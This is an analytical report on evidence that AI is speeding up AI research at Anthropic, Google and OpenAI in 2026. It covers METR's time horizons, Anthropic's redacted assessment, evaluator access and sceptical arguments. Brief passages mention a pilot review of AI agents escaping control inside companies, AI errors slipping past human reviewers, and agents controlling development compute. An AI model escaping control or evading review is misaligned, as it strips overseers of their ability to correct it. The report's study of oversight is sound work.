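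The longest time horizons are also too uncertain to show a change in the trend. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). That interval spans more than three and a half doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the recent pace. The old test had few very long tasks, and for many of those METR had guessed how long a person would take. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy Lee warned in April that the time-horizon chart might soon be obsolete.

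Cotra's forecasts show how easily one result can mislead. In January 2026, Cotra's median guess for the time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. After the Opus 4.6 result, this looked much too low. The 27 hours that METR reported in November is close to the original guess, although the new tasks make the comparison loose.

The update also included work that is harder to grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The 3.6-month figure therefore describes tasks with checkable answers. Naam (2026) points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that internal data from OpenAI and Google give much shorter horizons for everyday research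 work.

The time-horizon record supports a new steady rate since about 2024. It gives no clear sign that the rate has risen again.

### Whether reinforcement learning gave a one-time boost

The leading alternative explanation to a feedback loop is that AI companies found a new training method, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and used up most of its easy gains within a few years. From 2024, companies used it on a much larger scale to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

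*METR Time Horizons* argues that the resulting speedup is temporary. Reinforcement learning is cheap to expand at first because it uses so little compute. If it takes up 1% of the training budget, multiplying it by 30 raises the total bill by only 29%. Another thirtyfold increase would make that bill nearly eight times as large. From then on, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the whole budget, and progress should slow down.

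The post forecast that this would happen in 2026 or 2027, with the doubling time returning to seven months. Even then, two years of faster growth would have left time horizons about ten times longer than on the old trend, which is a lead of about two years.

In April 2026, Epoch AI found good evidence that AI progress had sped up. It tested eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that shoots up to infinity, on four measures of AI ability. It fitted each curve to the early data, compared its predictions with the next six months of results, and then repeated this with more of the data. On three of the measures (ECI, time horizons and a mathematics index), a pair of straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

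The fourth measure comes from WeirdML, a programming test that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools. A single straight line fitted the scores best. This is roughly what you would expect if the speedup came from a training method aimed at particular kinds of work, since developers haven't concentrated on tasks like these. A general speedup in AI research should have shown up here too, unless researchers ignored such tasks. But the test had little data from before reasoning models, so this evidence is only suggestive.

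Epoch AI could not determine whether the faster trend was steady or still getting steeper, because several curves that bend upwards fit the data nearly as well as the two lines. The result also does not show how long the effect will last. A one-time boost alone would cause a jump with no change in slope, but Epoch AI found both a jump and a steeper slope. The steeper slope could still be temporary if companies were scaling up reinforcement learning throughout the period.

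Readers of *METR Time Horizons* found some support for a slowdown in the 80% time horizon, a stricter version of the measure that gives the length of task a model completes 80% of the time. One reader thought it had stagnated after GPT-4, risen fast as reinforcement learning grew, and returned to its earlier slope after OpenAI's o3 in 2025. Opus 4.6 was exactly on the existing trend line for the 80% time horizon but above trend for the 50% one. The post's author wanted to see more models before calling this a trend.

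The November figure of 3.6 months is evidence that a slowdown had not begun by then, but it doesn't refute the boost explanation, which allowed for a slowdown as late as 2027. The boost may also have been fading while AI's help with research grew, with the two roughly cancelling out and keeping the doubling time steady. dprkay thinks reinforcement learning already takes such a large share of training compute that companies may be unable to double it again. If so, continued progress at the current pace through 2027 would be considerably better evidence for a feedback loop than the record so far.

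### Discoveries and revenue

All these measures rely on benchmarks, and developers can train their models to do well on them. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR instead examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate of discovery. Algorithms are the most relevant of the three to a feedback loop, because a more efficient algorithm can sometimes make AI cheaper to train or run.

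Counts of discoveries can mislead because a new tool can clear a backlog. If a field has 1,000 open problems and a new model can solve 100 of them, people who try it on all of them may record 100 solutions in three months, after which the field returns to its usual rate. The count would show a sharp acceleration followed by a slump, although the model never changed. The number of discoveries also rises when more people search, or when a company spends heavily on a demonstration. To distinguish a new steady rate from a rising one, researchers would need to follow several generations of models and see whether each burst was larger than the last for about the same effort.

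The cause of progress is easier to identify when records name who made each discovery. In April 2026, METR sorted human and AI contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Each new record in the contest is a small software improvement with a known author. However, the contest's model is small enough for anyone to train in minutes, so it differs greatly from the systems that Anthropic builds.

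Todd prefers revenue as a measure because it is hard to game when customers have to pay. The leading AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at a rate of about eightfold a year in early 2026. The growth rate therefore appears to be rising.

Much of the rise in the growth rate comes from adding two companies' revenue together. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year, and Anthropic's tenfold. If one company has revenue of 10 that grows 3.5-fold a year and another has revenue of 1 that grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company's growth has sped up. Anthropic did grow unusually fast in the first quarter of 2026, at an annualised rate of 81-fold, but Todd doubted that the world had enough compute to sustain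 it.

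## What outsiders cannot see, and what would show it

METR published its assessment on 5 November 2026, about a year after Anthropic's faster trend began. Until then, people outside the company had to judge its progress from released models, Anthropic's documents about itself, and tests that were becoming too easy. Each of these can make a speedup look smaller than it is or hide it.

### One jump or a faster trend

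Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, scored far above its predecessors. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of that jump, suggested that the faster progress might be temporary. According to leaked information, Mythos belonged to a new, larger tier of models. If Anthropic had used an unusual amount of compute, later models might improve more slowly again, though perhaps still faster than before Mythos.

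This was a sensible reading. As Mowshowitz accepts, in November it was still consistent with the released models alone, and only the unreleased ones are clear evidence against it.

A delay before release can hide a change of pace. Suppose a company's progress rises from 15 points a year to 30, and it releases each model three months after its staff start using it. Four months after the change, the staff have a model five points above the old trend. The best released model reflects only one month at the new pace, so it is 1.25 points above the trend, which is too little to distinguish from measurement error.

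Outsiders see the same curve three months late if the delay stays at three months, but they see a flatter curve if the delay grows. If it lengthens from two months to five over a year, released models advance by only nine months of the company's progress in that time. They gain 22.5 points instead of 30, so a company that has doubled its old pace of 15 points a year appears to have sped up by only 50%.

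Outsiders miss more progress when the delay is longer. With time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, a three-week delay hides a gain of about 14%, while a six-month delay hides a more than threefold gain.

AI companies can also get more than outsiders can out of a publicly available model. The AI policy analyst Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users do. The figure is rough, but a company that can run thousands of agents on a problem may learn things about a model that a tester with a normal account won't.

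METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that testing before release does not adequately manage AI risk. Such tests suit products like cars, which mainly endanger the people who buy them. A model that helps build its successor does some of that work before any customer can use it.

One remedy is to date each model from the day most employees could use it, as METR did. A company could publish those dates and the models' scores without explaining how it trained them. Outsiders would still have trouble checking Anthropic's scores. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version of the capability index uses hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal, and about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data. Few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so the scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. More tests of Anthropic's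 models on public benchmarks would strengthen that link.

### Forecasts that came in low

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. In April, Redwood guessed that AI multiplied the work of Anthropic's researchers by about 1.55. Under Redwood's formula, that makes overall progress 1.18 times as fast, which is within Greenblatt's range.

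METR's November figures imply a much larger effect. If Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, and would have been 1.2 times the old pace without AI, then AI is making progress about 1.7 times as fast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project call this "very unexpected". They calculate that the real speedup is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the project's scenario in which AI takes over AI research.

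In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected faster progress than anyone else in the group, had given a 50% chance that AI would make a company's human researchers dispensable before 2029. By 10 November, everyone who wrote the update thought this would probably happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They made this large shift within three months, mostly because of one assessment whose main evidence they could not read.

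Mowshowitz was surprised that METR's assessment surprised anyone, including METR's own team, which had not expected a substantial acceleration. Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for some time that AI was speeding up their research. About six weeks before the assessment, Anthropic had estimated the speedup at 1.5 times or more in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the document it publishes with a new model). Mowshowitz thought that people who changed their minds a lot in November had made a mistake earlier.

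The system card is good evidence for this because it gave a specific, public figure. The companies' general statements are weaker evidence, since a company that needs investors has a reason to make them whether or not they are true. Forecasters also knew that people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, but a constant exaggeration doesn't hide a trend. Anthropic's staff reported a gain of about four times in April and 12 times in October, and if they exaggerated by the same factor both times, the real gain tripled. The comparison is rough because the October figure came from informal polls in which, as Brinsa explains, employees voted with emoji on the company's chat system.

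The low forecasts could still turn out to be right. METR said that a total speedup of 1.3 would not have surprised it. If AI caused 80% of that increase, it would be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.23, which is within Greenblatt's range.

Forecasters can reduce this kind of dispute by agreeing beforehand on what would change their minds. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a small pilot study from August 2025, reports estimates from eight experts on AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. They estimated the chance that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as much AI progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. This would be a threefold speedup, so a doubling at one company doesn't settle the question.

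They then said how particular test results would change their forecasts. If AI beat people at open-ended research projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median would rise to 18%, while the experts' would hardly change. Neither group would change its forecast much if AI beat people on RE-Bench, a set of day-long AI research tasks, because many of them already expected that by 2027.

### When the tests become too easy

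A test that models have nearly solved can make accelerating progress look like a slowdown. Under the formula behind the capability index, a model whose ability is 10 points above a test's difficulty might get 73% of the questions right. If the next model is 15 points better, it scores 92%. If the one after that is another 30 points better, it scores 99.6%. The second gain in ability is twice as large as the first, but it raises the score by only 7 percentage points, compared with 19 for the first.

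Easy tests are also a problem for a company that wants to show its models are safe. While a model fails a test of research ability, the company can argue that the model lacks that ability. Once the model passes, the test can't show how far the model's abilities exceed what the test requires.

By early 2026, Anthropic had said in a system card that all its tests of AI research ability were close to their limit. *wunan's shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, drew attention to the statement. The card also reported that heavy users thought AI had doubled their productivity. One reader replied "I basically just don't believe it" and pointed to METR's 2025 trial. The trial was a good reason to doubt the productivity figure, but it had no bearing on whether the tests still worked.

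Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued, mainly from a survey of 16 employees, that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, released in May, explains why the survey was weak evidence. The key question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the tools around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each put the chance at 45% would have produced the same result as sixteen who put it at 1%.

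Five of the 16 participants at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. Following up only on answers that imply high risk can lower the final estimate even if everyone is honest. The survey also had a table labelled as covering capabilities "we don't expect to see", which may have nudged people toward lower answers.

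METR made another criticism that matters more for detecting a feedback loop. Anthropic had tried to rule out full automation, but AI could greatly speed up progress long before that. METR's example is an AI that writes all the code, runs all the experiments and analyses the results while people decide only the overall direction. The November assessment supports this, since METR judged that Anthropic's pace had doubled while people were still doing the most important work.

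METR nevertheless agreed in May that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 was very low. Its main reasons came from outside the risk report. METR had tested the model, and the public had used it for months without anyone credibly reporting that it had automated a field of research. This kind of reassurance is available only for released models and takes time to accumulate. When METR sent Anthropic its finished review on 27 April, the company had already announced Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

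The survey is fairly easy to fix. METR recommended asking more people, wording the questions neutrally, and letting respondents give any percentage. The tests are harder to replace. For its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) used an open-ended research task in which an agent writes a report, a contest to train a small model on a limited budget, and a test of conceptual argument.

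Even month-long projects might not stay difficult for AI models for long. In November, the best public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours about half the time. If that length kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach a month of work (about 170 hours) in nine or ten months. Designing such projects and paying people to complete them for comparison could easily take as long.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

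Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August. The company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report's security content, noted that this rating carried "less conviction" than before because the company's best tests were no longer informative. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), written for investors, reported that AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, though the company did not yet believe AI had doubled its speed.

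Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the public report said "not yet by a factor of 2", but the private version that METR read was less certain. The private report's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that exceeding two overall "seems plausible". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

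No measurement of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but readers could not tell from it that the company might already have passed the threshold. A range and a probability would have informed them better. For example, a company could say that its best estimate is 1.9, with a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2.

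METR, which had access to the private version, later judged that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe but had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold. These findings are compatible, because an early warning should come before the danger. But METR published them 16 weeks after 15 July, which is about as long as time horizons have recently taken to double.

Anthropic used more cautious language. In its S-1, the document that a US company files before selling shares to the public, it said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra quotes this line from early November and concludes that Anthropic had already met it. People with much the same evidence can disagree because the threshold leaves several things open:

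- **The starting point.** The baseline is the company's fastest earlier pace, not its average. If the average was 15 points a year but the best stretch ran at 18, a pace of 30 is twice the average but only 1.7 times the best stretch.
- **AI's share.** The cause has to be plausibly AI. If progress has doubled but AI alone accounts for a factor of about 1.7, it isn't obvious whether the condition holds.
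- **Expected progress.** Anthropic also meets the threshold if it expects to see the doubling, and outsiders have no way to check what a company expects.

Anthropic also measures the speedup itself and decides whether it has reached the threshold. Fixing the comparison period in advance would remove the first ambiguity. Publishing the estimate at regular intervals would make a single threshold less important, because readers could see the figure rise from 1.3 to 1.6 instead of waiting for an announcement at 2.

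### What the redactions hide

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment before METR published it. METR was free to state its highest-level conclusions about risk and to disclose that redactions existed and whether they mattered. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had relied on, and said it did so to prevent competitors from using its secrets to move faster.

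The redactions affect some of the most important questions. Cotra, who did not see the unredacted version, notes that Anthropic removed METR's reasons for believing that AI is the main cause of the faster pace. Mowshowitz adds that the analysis of possible bottlenecks is also missing. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's conclusion that nothing obvious would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers can't examine the argument for this conclusion, which matters because a shortage of compute for experiments is one of the main reasons to expect a loop to fade.

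Independent readers can therefore check the capability scores and the trend METR fitted to them, but they have to take most of the causal explanation on trust. METR acknowledged that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". It said that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it.

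Anthropic's reason for the redactions deserves some weight. If the company has found a way to speed up research, publishing it would help competitors do the same, which is bad for anyone who wants AI development to go more slowly. But secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's scaling policy, acknowledged that the material is commercially sensitive and that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Outsiders can't tell how much of the missing material would have helped a competitor.

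A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's interpretation without revealing anything to competitors. Anthropic could also release the redacted passages after a delay, since details about a training method lose much of their commercial value once newer methods replace it.

### How much access evaluators get

The terms of METR's work with Anthropic have varied widely in 2026. For Mythos 5.1, METR tested the model briefly and relied mainly on what the company told it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is a fairly light review based entirely on Anthropic's internal version of that report. The table compares these two projects with METR's other two.

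| METR's project | Evidence | Anthropic's control over the text | Redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of February risk report | the report, a confidential supplement, answers to questions | could veto or redact | none |
| Mythos 5.1, September | 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire, an interview, ten business days of testing | could edit, but METR approved the final text | none stated |
| Misalignment review, October | the internal risk report | could veto or redact | none |
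| Research speedup, November | eleven weeks of internal data and interviews | could redact non-public information | most of the key evidence |

The project with the best access also had by far the most important redactions. This is expected, because evaluators who see more secrets have more that they can't publish. A review without redactions may only mean that the company showed the evaluators little sensitive information.

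The right to veto matters even if a company never uses it, because readers might not learn of a review the company had blocked. METR said in the spring that it wanted to limit companies to redactions. After Anthropic announced new arrangements for independent evaluators, Jurkovic and colleagues expected future terms to be different.

Outsiders with access to only one company can't tell whether the whole industry has sped up. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a precedent for broader access, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part. The companies' redactions didn't affect the report's conclusions, apart from exceptions that METR noted in the text. But that pilot examined the risk of AI agents escaping control inside the companies. Comparing research speed would require the companies to share training and staffing data that they guard much more closely.

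### Numbers that companies could report

Some useful indicators reveal little about methods. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research and of the effects, but consider none reliable on its own. The table lists four of these measures and adds, for each, the change that a stronger feedback loop should cause and another possible cause of that change.

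| Measure | Change from a stronger loop | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research spending that goes on compute rather than staff | rises | larger training runs |
| How the company divides its compute | more goes to running AI agents that do research | agents that use more compute per task |
| How researchers spend their time | less coding, more directing and checking | different projects |
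| Number of researchers | fewer for the same pace of progress | work moved to contractors |

Chan and colleagues think companies can track the spending share, the division of compute and the headcount relatively easily. Recording researchers' time takes more effort, and randomised comparisons of people and AI take even more.

Other measures concern oversight, such as how often AI makes high-stakes decisions and how many of its errors get past human reviewers. If both rose, a company would be relying more on AI while missing more of its mistakes. Another proposal is for companies to compare how much AI speeds up safety research with how much it speeds up work on capabilities.

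In its May review, METR recommended tracking the efficiency of AI software over time and the spending on each research input. Together these would give an estimate of the returns to research, *r*, which no benchmark can provide. But the research input has to include the work that AI does, which is difficult to count.

Companies may refuse to publish these figures, for the same reasons Anthropic gave for its redactions. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect some of them in confidence and perhaps release only industry totals. Totals would protect each company's secrets, but they could hide a speedup at a single company. Independent researchers can estimate headcount and compute use from public sources.

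Existing law covers part of this. In January 2026, METR published a guide for laboratory staff that covers California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the European Union's Code of Practice. SB 53 requires the largest developers to send a state office regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The requirement covers unreleased models, but the summaries are exempt from public-records requests.

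The duty depends on risk rather than on the pace of research, so it could miss some cases. METR's November review describes one in which the risk of catastrophe was low but the company had plausibly passed its threshold for acceleration. A duty to report the estimated speedup, its range and the method used to estimate it would cover such cases.

Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's more forceful proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let legislators read the unredacted assessment. But a subpoena is useful only once somebody suspects there is something to find, and in this case suspicion became widespread only after Anthropic had given METR access.

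## The case that no runaway is under way

Anthropic keeps most of the evidence about its research speed secret, but two rivals, Google and OpenAI, published more of theirs in the autumn of 2026. Google found no significant speedup in its AI development. OpenAI found that its AI agents, working without human help, still failed more than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, made the sceptical case in two long essays. He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI and expects it to advance faster than nearly any other technology, but he doubts that this feedback loop is strong enough to run away.

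### A steady line at Google

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report on a new model, concludes that AI is automating some parts of AI R&D but has not significantly accelerated the whole process. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, yet the laboratory's internal capability index had kept rising at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment. The article also says that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

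The 88% is hard to interpret because a person counts as steering a change whether they write it by hand or spend a few minutes directing an agent. If people still made those changes entirely by hand, and every change took equally long, handing over the other 12% would make the work only 1.14 times as fast. If people now spent a tenth of the old time on each of those changes, the work would go 11 times as fast.

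The steady index is much better evidence because it measures the models this work produces. It shows that AI can write most of a company's code without making the company's models improve noticeably faster.

Google's leaders have sounded more excited. 凤凰网's *布林称谷歌Gemini 4模型开始自助研发* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes the company's co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October that Google's AI development was accelerating and that its models had begun to help build their successors. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, told the *Financial Times* in an interview on 29 November that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in both the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release, according to Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026). Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) adds that AI agents already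 control part of the compute used to develop the next Gemini models.

These remarks don't necessarily contradict the October finding. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, and the safety report covered only the first. AI's help may also have kept the index on its old trend as improvements got harder to find, much as new computers kept chip design at a steady pace. Naam similarly argues that AI companies may need better AI just to maintain their speed.

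Four releases in five weeks are weak evidence either way, since a company can release several versions of one generation of models without improving any faster. A few more months of data from the same index would be more useful.

### How much stronger the loop would have to be

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the self-improvement loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He argues that impressive gains on AI tests bring sharply diminishing returns in practice, that ideas get harder to find, and that companies need exponentially more resources, including compute, to keep up the pace.

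Naam's estimate puts the strength of today's loop at 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 is the point at which the loop sustains itself, as in Turing's atomic pile. Such a loop would eventually make AI progress between 1.1 and 1.25 times as fast as it would be without the feedback. METR's central figures for Anthropic imply that AI already speeds up progress there by a factor of about 1.7, which would require a strength of at least 0.41. Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculated a strength of 0.56, which they thought was probably too high.

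| Estimate | Strength of the loop | Eventual speedup | Further strengthening needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naam, low end | 0.1 | 1.1-fold | 10-fold |
| Naam, high end | 0.2 | 1.25-fold | 5-fold |
| Implied by METR's central figures | 0.41 | 1.7-fold | 2.4-fold |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 0.56 | 2.3-fold | 1.8-fold |

METR's assessment is a reason to think Naam's estimate is too low for Anthropic, but it doesn't refute his conclusion, because all four rows are below the threshold. The gap between the two estimates could disappear, since the strength would be about 0.19 at the low end of METR's range.

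All these estimates describe the loop at one moment, but AI's share of research work is growing fast, so the loop could reach the threshold within a few years. Nobody knows how fast its strength is changing. If its strength doubled every year, it would reach the threshold in 15 months from 0.41, or in less than three years from 0.15.

Naam says that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and that better data is needed. The economist Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, calls himself agnostic and expects the AI of 2040 to "look godlike" with or without an explosion.

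### Minutes at work, hours on benchmarks

In November, Naam used better data to compare the length of tasks that AI completes in real work at OpenAI and Google with the length that benchmark scores imply. He took the benchmark lengths from estimates that convert scores on Epoch AI's capability index (ECI) into METR's time horizons. He required an 80% success rate, stricter than METR's usual 50%.

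For 1 September, the conversion gave the best models a time horizon of 26.7 hours. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. When Naam instead used the scores of the models those companies were running, the ratios fell to 33 and 41. The original *AI 2027* scenario was further off, with ratios of 111 and 114. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than either the benchmark trend or the scenario predicted.

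Naam blames the kind of task in benchmarks. A computer must be able to mark the answers right or wrong, which favours problems tidier than those in real research.

The OpenAI figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports how often agents completed, without human intervention, the tasks researchers gave them. The first two rows below show those results, and the last two are a rough reconstruction that assumes success falls smoothly as tasks get longer.

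| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied length at 50% success | 50 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The reconstruction puts OpenAI's 80% length at about 16 minutes, close to Naam's figure of 12. It also supports his claim that this length has hardly grown.

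At 50% success, however, the length grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. That is slower than the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues found on METR's tasks, but still fast exponential growth. The gap in level is also smaller. METR's best result of 27 hours is about 12 times OpenAI's 2.2 hours, rather than 33 or 133 times.

METR's figure of 27 hours also casts doubt on the converted figure of 26.7 hours. Models succeed less often on longer tasks, so a model's 80% length must be shorter than its 50% length. If the best public models complete 27-hour tasks only half the time, they can hardly complete 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. Naam's largest ratios are therefore good evidence against converting ECI scores in this way, but weaker evidence against METR's direct measurements.

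The 80% length is also very sensitive to tasks that no agent could complete, an objection that Naam discusses in an addendum. An agent that succeeds half the time on four-hour tasks, and whose odds of success double whenever the task length halves, reaches 80% at one hour. If 15% of its tasks are impossible, perhaps because the instructions leave out something essential, it has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which it can do only if they take 15 minutes or less. Its 50% length shrinks by a much smaller proportion, from 4 hours to 2.8. If a fifth or more of the tasks were impossible, no agent could reach 80%.

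The tasks at OpenAI also changed between March and October. The Rundown AI notes that researchers may have learned which tasks to delegate, which would make the agents' improvement look larger than it was. Researchers may also have grown more confident and handed over harder work, which would have the opposite effect.

Whether 50% or 80% matters more depends on how easily people can spot a failure. An agent with a 46% success rate has an 84% chance of getting at least one of three independent attempts right. Such an agent is almost as good as a reliable one if a quick test can pick out the correct attempt, but it may not be worth using if a researcher has to study all three to find it.

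### Judgement without an answer key

Newsroom America explains that reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. METR's tests support this, since none of the evaluations that AI models designed was useful to its staff.

In interviews, OpenAI's researchers similarly criticised the agents for their research judgement and for producing so much "AI slop". When the researchers discussed ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited those ideas to people.

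The weaknesses extend beyond judgement. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents did well at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). Inference code is fairly easy to test, so a lack of quick feedback can't fully explain the failures.

Salvaggio, who questions the "self" in recursive self-improvement, cites a technical paper that treats every improvement loop as a bet that some signal can replace human judgement. The signal might be a test that a piece of code has to pass, or how well a small model performs after a change to the training recipe. There is no such signal for deciding which question deserves a year's work. On this view, AI improves the parts of AI development that have a good signal while people continue to supply the rest, so the "self" that improves is much smaller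 than the whole system.

Salvaggio also worries that many copies of one model will all try the same things. He compares this to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker until the sound becomes a howl. He argues that a loop needs varied input to keep producing new ideas, and that agents with the same training don't supply much.

Models are getting better at coming up with ideas, which partly answers this argument. OpenAI's researchers credited people with the ideas behind one model, but they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, helped generate key insights for the pretraining of a later one, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human edge would last.

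Poor judgement also matters less when ideas take little time and computing power to test. If one in five of a good researcher's ideas works and only one in 50 of an AI's does, the AI has to test ten times as many to get the same number of successes. The extra testing is a serious obstacle if each idea takes a thousand chips and a week, but not if it takes a minute.

METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that progress doesn't have to wait until AI has good judgement. The Rundown AI reports that, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction, with a person supervising, and Claude itself produced some of the ratings behind the figure. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) described much the same division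 of labour in August, with people choosing the goals and validating the results. AI's weaker judgement is a good reason to think that AI research isn't close to running without people, but it is weak evidence that AI can't speed the work up.

### The cost of checking

People at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic spend time checking AI's work. At Google, a person must review each code change before anyone can submit it, according to 凤凰网.

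According to OpenAI's figures, agents ran for an average of nearly 46 hours per researcher per day in October (5.7 eight-hour workdays), an elevenfold increase. If checking takes a tenth as long as the agents run, a researcher spends about four and a half hours a day on it. If the agents then run twice as long, checking takes more than nine hours, and the researcher either leaves some of the work unchecked or lets it pile up.

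A recent example from mathematics shows that AI-generated results can be published with errors. On 6 October, OpenAI published a large batch of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised another 14, and it made more corrections later in the month. Three withdrawals are few for such a large batch, but mathematics is one of the easier fields to check, and OpenAI supplied many of the proofs in a form that a computer could verify.

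The obvious solution is to have AI check AI, which works best when the checkers make different mistakes. If three reviewers each miss 10% of bugs independently, only one bug in a thousand gets past all three, compared with one in ten if the reviewers are copies that overlook the same bugs. Salvaggio's concern about identical agents therefore applies to checking at least as much as to generating ideas.

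However, some checks in AI research need little human effort. If an agent reports that a new method makes training 5% more efficient, researchers can train one model with it and one without. This uses compute, but nobody has to read all the agent's work. People can also approve the result instead of checking each step. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and asked an engineer whether to put it into use. This saves a lot of time, provided the engineer understands the repair well enough to reject a bad one.

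### Slow averages and fast teams

A company's average research speed can hide a large speedup in a small group. If five researchers out of a hundred become ten times as fast and the rest don't change, the average rises by only 45% and the median doesn't move. If those five develop the methods for the next model, the model may improve much faster than one would expect from either figure.

According to OpenAI's figures, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at the company's public prices. The heaviest users used as much as $23,000 worth a day, according to Udinmwen. Spending doesn't measure results, but it does show that the typical researcher relies on agents much less than the heaviest users do.

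The typical researcher's answers still favour the sceptics. OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team they would hypothetically give up for three months of access to the best agents, and the median answer was 40%. If six people with agents do as much work as ten without, each is about 1.7 times as productive. By Redwood Research's formula, that would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Even this estimate may be too high, because ten people lose more time coordinating than six do, so each of the six could match the larger team's output with a smaller gain in productivity.

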